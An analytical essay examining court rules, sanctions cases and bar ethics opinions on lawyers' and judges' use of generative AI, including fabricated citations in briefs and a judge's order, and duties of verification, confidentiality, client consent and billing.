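The court's file of comments, Fifth Circuit (2024), lists seventeen commenters. Several thought the rule pointless. Brian King of New Orleans predicted that AI rules would fade like pet rocks and fidget spinners. Joshua Cottle of San Antonio argued that Rule 11 already covered the problem, and attached a version of his argument that ChatGPT had written. Elefant noted that fake citations are much older than chatbots. She quoted a 1972 Supreme Court opinion about a prisoner who invented cases such as "Aesop v. Fables" and wrote decisions for them, which other prisoners then cited as real.

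Others found the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso, who heads the law firm Carlton Fields, called it "almost worse than no policy at all". He objected that a lawyer could let ChatGPT write the whole brief and have a first-year associate check that the cases existed. Nobody would have done the research that shows which arguments the brief had missed. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, wanted the reviewer to be an attorney or someone working under an attorney's direct supervision, not just "a human".

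Andrew Gould of Houston supported the rule's aim but worried about its check boxes. He had begun trying out an AI search function in Westlaw and did not know which box he would have to tick. If he ticked the second, a judge might read his brief with more suspicion, however carefully he had worked. He proposed a single statement for everyone, that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, writing for himself and Grossman, went further and proposed a rule that did not mention AI. Every filer would certify that "all citations and legal analysis" had been reviewed for accuracy.

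That wording meets most of Browning's objections. Lawyers don't have to work out what counts as generative AI or reveal which tools they use, and careful users have no reason to avoid AI. The wording can still be criticized as redundant, and that objection prevailed. In the Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the judges declined to adopt a special rule "at this time". They reminded lawyers to check their filings "as the rules already require" and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. The notice cites appellate rule 6(b)(1)(B), apparently a mistake for 46(b)(1)(B).

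On 10 June 2024, the Fifth Circuit posted its decision not to adopt a proposed AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). Browning's article came out nine days later and still treated the proposal as pending. Grimm called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, and both he and Grossman hoped that other courts would follow it. Their position was firmer than in 2023, when they and Brown had accepted court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, as a better alternative to individual orders.

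### Fletcher v. Experian

The Fifth Circuit returned to the subject on 18 February 2026. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without minimally investigating the client's claims. They appealed, and Heather Hersh of the same firm filed the reply brief. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations in the brief and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact. For example, Hersh cited one case as reversing a sanctions award when it had affirmed the award. The appeal succeeded anyway, because the judges found that Jaffer should have had a better chance to defend himself.

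When the court asked Hersh to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When asked directly, she admitted using it, but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She named six sources for the quotations. The judges searched the case summaries on three of the websites and found none of the suspect quotations. Two other sources, Casetext and vLex, were generative AI products, though the court did not find that either had caused the errors. The court concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it. It fined her $2,500 and said the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

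Elrod, the court's chief judge, also defended the 2024 decision. She wrote that existing rules were "well equipped to handle these types of cases", because they let an appeals court discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and courts have an inherent power to punish abuse of their process. But she also wrote that hallucinated citations had become a greater problem "despite numerous news stories, CLE presentations, scholarly articles, and judicial entreaties".

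Her remark casts doubt on Browning's recommendation, since continuing education classes and articles are the kind of teaching he favors. But it doesn't measure their effect, because nobody knows how many fake citations there would have been without them. The remark casts just as much doubt on the court's conclusion in 2024, by Elrod's account, that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct with AI. Fletcher shows that those rules are enough to punish such misconduct, but not that they deter it.

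The rejected certificate might not have stopped Hersh, who could have ticked a box without checking anything. But when she filed the brief, she would have had to state whether she had used AI. Instead, the judges had to question her twice before she admitted it.

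## Is education by the bar a better answer?

Browning would rather have bar organisations guide and teach lawyers than have courts write AI rules for them. He also wants law firms to adopt policies on generative AI that explain how the tools work and where they go wrong. Under such a policy, lawyers could use AI to support their own judgment but not to replace it. They would review every document AI had helped produce, check any information it supplied, and make sure clients knew about and consented to the use of AI.

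Browning offers no evidence that firms with such policies make fewer mistakes, but one survey he cites suggests that junior lawyers need the training. In that Thomson Reuters survey from early 2023, 80% of partners said their firms had concerns about the risks of generative AI, compared with 44% of associates, who are more junior. A firm's policy does much less for a lawyer who works alone, with nobody else to enforce it.

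### The taskforces

Browning describes four taskforces on AI, set up by MIT, the State Bar of Texas, the New York State Bar Association and the American Bar Association (ABA). He writes that MIT convened its group "in reaction to" Mata. But the web page he cites is dated 28 February 2023, the day before Peter LoDuca signed the filing with the invented cases, so Mata can't have prompted the taskforce. It may have influenced the draft principles MIT had released by early August.

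Browning singles out two proposals by the Texas taskforce, which he chaired until June 2024. The taskforce wanted one hour of Texas lawyers' compulsory continuing education to cover technology, and it wanted the state bar's ethics committee to issue an opinion on AI. The committee issued Opinion 705 in February 2025 and said it was responding to the taskforce's request. It is less clear what happened to the technology hour. In *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, a 2025 article on AI and appeals courts, Browning says the taskforce recommended teaching lawyers and judges about AI, but he doesn't say whether Texas made an hour of it compulsory.

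A compulsory hour of education is a form of regulation, so even Browning's own taskforce did not rely on voluntary education alone. The New York State Bar's taskforce went further and suggested new rules on AI. The New York City Bar, a separate organisation, thought new rules were premature because the technology was changing so fast.

### How much checking is enough?

An ethics opinion explains how existing professional rules apply to a situation. It is usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignores it may still break the rule it explains. Browning had guidance for lawyers from two state bars to discuss: the Florida Bar's proposed Opinion 24-1 and the practical guidance California's state bar issued in November 2023. Browning and Brescia later reprinted Florida's final opinion in their conference materials, along with one from the ABA, one from Texas and two from the New York City Bar.

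Florida's draft opinion would have required lawyers to "always" review AI's work, as they must review a paralegal's. The final opinion, of 19 January 2024, dropped "always" and requires review where a paralegal's work would need it. Lawyers must still verify all research that AI performs. Browning's article came out five months later but describes only the draft.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, of 29 July 2024, departs further from Browning's advice to check everything. It allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise 1,000 contracts need not read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

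This is practical, but a small test can miss occasional errors. If the tool gets one summary in a hundred wrong, a test of 50 has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes, and the full set would contain about ten. The ABA committee also suggests that tools designed for law may need less checking, especially if the lawyer's past experience with them has been good. But it cites the Stanford finding that these tools hallucinate too.

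For court filings, the committee is as strict as Browning. Lawyers must review the analysis as well as the citations, correct misleading arguments, and add any controlling decision that was left out. The Texas committee says lawyers should "always verify the accuracy of any responses", with no exceptions for any kind of work.

The New York City Bar's Opinion 2024-5 requires lawyers to check the AI's findings and add human research to them. Gary Sasso objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate on the grounds that checking citations does not reveal what a brief has missed. The Bar's research requirement answers that objection, and Browning's list has no equivalent.

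### What can a lawyer put into the tool?

Most of these committees worry about "self-learning" tools, which keep what users type and may draw on it when answering someone else. A lawyer who describes a client's confidential settlement offer to such a tool could reveal the offer to a stranger.

The ABA committee points out that this can happen even if only one firm uses the tool. Firms sometimes set up an "ethical wall" to keep lawyers with a conflict of interest away from a client's files. If the tool learns from those files, it may reveal their contents to those lawyers.

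The committees mostly agree that lawyers should read the tool's terms of use, find out who can see what they enter and how long the company keeps it, and ask an expert if they can't tell. The New York City Bar adds that terms change, so lawyers should recheck them periodically. It also advises against entering details that identify a client, even with the client's consent. This advice is more practical than Browning's own recommendations, which do not tell firms how to choose a safe tool.

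An opponent in a lawsuit may also try to obtain a person's exchanges with a chatbot. In Warner v. Gilbarco, decided in February 2026, the defendants asked for everything about a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI in the case. Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, refused. He held that the material was not open to discovery and that the work-product rule would protect it even if it were. The defendants argued that she had given up that protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that AI programs "are tools, not persons" and that people lose the protection by disclosing their work to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

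Warner should ease Browning's worry that scrutiny of AI use will expose lawyers' strategy. But it is still unsafe to paste a client's secrets into a public chatbot. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, is easier to lose than work-product protection, and a lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality applies whether or not an opponent asks for the material.

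### When must the client agree?

Browning advises that clients should know about and consent to every use of generative AI. MIT's taskforce had proposed much the same, a duty of notice and consent "in all usage of AI applications", but the later opinions are narrower.

- Florida recommends getting consent before using an outside company's program if that would disclose confidential information. A firm that uses its own in-house system, and discloses nothing to outsiders, does not need it.
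- The ABA committee requires consent before a lawyer enters information about a client's case into a self-learning tool. A standard sentence in the contract with the client is not enough, because the client must understand the particular risks. Lawyers must also consult the client if AI will influence an important decision, such as which jurors to choose.
- Texas leaves more to the lawyer's judgment. Lawyers need consent if they are not reasonably satisfied that the tool will protect confidential information. Otherwise they should consider explaining the risks.
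- The New York City Bar requires consent before a lawyer shares confidential information with a tool that passes it on or lacks adequate security. It also suggests telling clients about uses of AI that are not yet routine, but sees no need to mention the grammar checker in Microsoft Word or the search in Westlaw.

The narrower approach is better. Browning objects to court orders that might make lawyers disclose Grammarly or an ordinary database search, but lawyers who followed his own advice would have to tell every client about the same tools and get permission. Clients have a stronger claim than courts to know how their lawyers work, but it is no easier to decide what counts as generative AI when the disclosure is to a client.

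The New York City Bar is as strict as Browning in one situation, when lawyers use AI tools to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with clients. Under its Opinion 2025-6, a lawyer needs the client's consent even if the software deletes the recording and keeps only the summary, because people speak differently when they know someone is recording them. If anyone may later rely on the summary, the lawyer should check it soon after the call, because an offhand remark can look like considered advice in writing.

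### Who benefits from the time saved?

Browning reports the Florida and California guidance on fees but doesn't address fees in his own recommendations. The later opinions cover them in more detail. If a lawyer who bills by the hour spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool and an hour checking its draft, the client pays for an hour and a quarter, even if the same job would once have taken five hours. The Texas committee says lawyers may not charge for the time "saved". Under the ABA opinion, they also can't normally charge for learning to use a tool unless the client asked for that tool.

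Lawyers who bill by the hour get paid for checking AI's work, so they have no financial reason to skip it. With a fixed fee, every hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit. The ABA committee warns that a fixed fee may become unreasonable if AI does most of the work, but doesn't discuss the incentive to skip checking. The Florida and New York City bars both suggest that lawyers consider alternatives to hourly billing, so the problem may become more common.

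### What can be traced to the article?

None of the five reprinted opinions cites Browning's article. Florida's final opinion came out before the article did. The New York City Bar says it modelled Opinion 2024-5 on California's guidance, and it takes the Stanford figure of 75% from the same Bloomberg Law report that Browning cites. These shared sources are enough to explain most of the resemblance. Opinion 705 is connected to Browning through the taskforce, which had proposed the opinion before his article came out.

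In October 2024, Brescia introduced his study of the courts' AI orders as the first to describe them and compare them with sanctions. Browning had described more than a dozen of those orders four months earlier.

Browning has kept using the article. He and Brescia included it in their packet for a 2026 conference of the federal military appeals court, along with two February 2026 rulings on AI and confidentiality, Warner and United States v. Heppner. The reprint still lists Florida and California as the only states whose ethics bodies had addressed lawyers' use of AI, although the packet also contains the Texas opinion. It also keeps his mistaken account of the penalties in Mata, as does his 2025 article.

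Browning's teaching has had a clearer effect than his writing. The Texas judges in Ex parte Lee cited his class when they explained why they suspected AI. But in that case the class helped judges recognise a bad brief only after a lawyer had filed it.

### The Hafer case

In 2025 Browning appeared before his former court on behalf of Heidi Hafer, a lawyer who had cited invented cases. Hafer was representing herself and her sister in a dispute over jewellery worth more than $1 million. Their parents had given them the jewellery, and a company to which the parents owed money wanted to recover it. Casady (2025) reported in *Litigation Roundup* that Hafer had cited four nonexistent cases on the Texas law of gifts in a brief of 16 May 2024, almost a year after the Mata ruling.

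The company's lawyers pointed out the problem in August 2024, but Hafer did not correct the brief. In April 2025 the court ordered her to produce the cases. She replied that she couldn't find them, had kept no record of her internet searches and couldn't work out where the citations had come from. She accepted full responsibility. Browning appeared with her as her lawyer at a hearing on 8 May.

In *Rochon-Eidsvig v. JGB Collateral* (2025), the Fifth Court of Appeals in Dallas found that Hafer had not intended to deceive the court but had failed in her duties of competence and candor. On 12 June it ordered her to take three hours of classes on ethics and five on technology, and to pay $2,500 towards the other side's legal fees. Two of the eight hours could come from classes on generative AI that she said she had already taken. The judges warned lawyers about AI in general terms, but did not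 say which tool, if any, had produced the fake cases.

The judges described the sanction as "designed to educate the attorney", which sounds much like Browning's preferred remedy. But the court ordered this education after the damage was done and combined it with a financial penalty. Training might have stopped Hafer from filing the brief unchecked. It is harder to see why she needed training to respond when her opponents told the court that four of her cases did not exist.

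No study mentioned here compares the error rates of lawyers with and without AI training. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. The Fifth Circuit observed in Fletcher that fake citations had become a greater problem despite such training, and Charlotin attributes the apparent decline during 2026 mainly to better software.

### Judges need guidance too

On 27 October 2023, the State Bar of Michigan issued what Browning calls the first and only ethics opinion on judges and generative AI. Under the opinion, judges must keep up with technology, including AI, and understand how the tools may affect their decisions. A judge who relied on a biased tool, for example, could damage public confidence in the court's impartiality.

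West Virginia had in fact issued an opinion two weeks earlier, as Browning's own 2025 article shows, and that opinion is also more specific. Judges there may use AI for research, but must never let it decide who wins. If they use it to help draft a ruling, they should decide the outcome first and tell the program what it is. They remain responsible for the result, as they would be for a law clerk's draft.

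In the 2025 article, Browning supports careful use of AI by appeals judges. He discusses Judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom wanted evidence of how ordinary people use the word, not a ruling. Browning found the approach cautious but saw a "glaring need for rules governing judicial use of generative AI". He also recommends more education for judges, so he does not treat rules and education as alternatives here, and he doesn't explain why lawyers should be different.

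Browning also imagined the damage to public trust if an American appeals court cited invented cases in an opinion. He wrote that this had happened in Brazil, but not yet in any US court. On 20 July 2025, five days after the production date on the published text, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges.

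*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate's order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who had never been part of the case. It also attributed four phrases to the law that the law did not contain, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. After the state pointed out errors, Wingate replaced the order with a backdated, corrected version and removed the original from public view. The corrected version still cited a case that did not exist. He later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law.

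Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, on an early draft, and that this draft had been issued by mistake without the usual review. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reported that, when the state appealed, one of the Fifth Circuit judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case. It also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court decisions, so the fabrications were not its only reason. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

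Wingate said his chambers already had a review procedure and failed to follow it, which a course on hallucinations would not necessarily have prevented. His remedy was a new plan for handling draft opinions, which is closer to the office policies Browning recommends for law firms than to a class. But a policy would not have helped when Wingate then replaced the order without explanation and called its errors "clerical".
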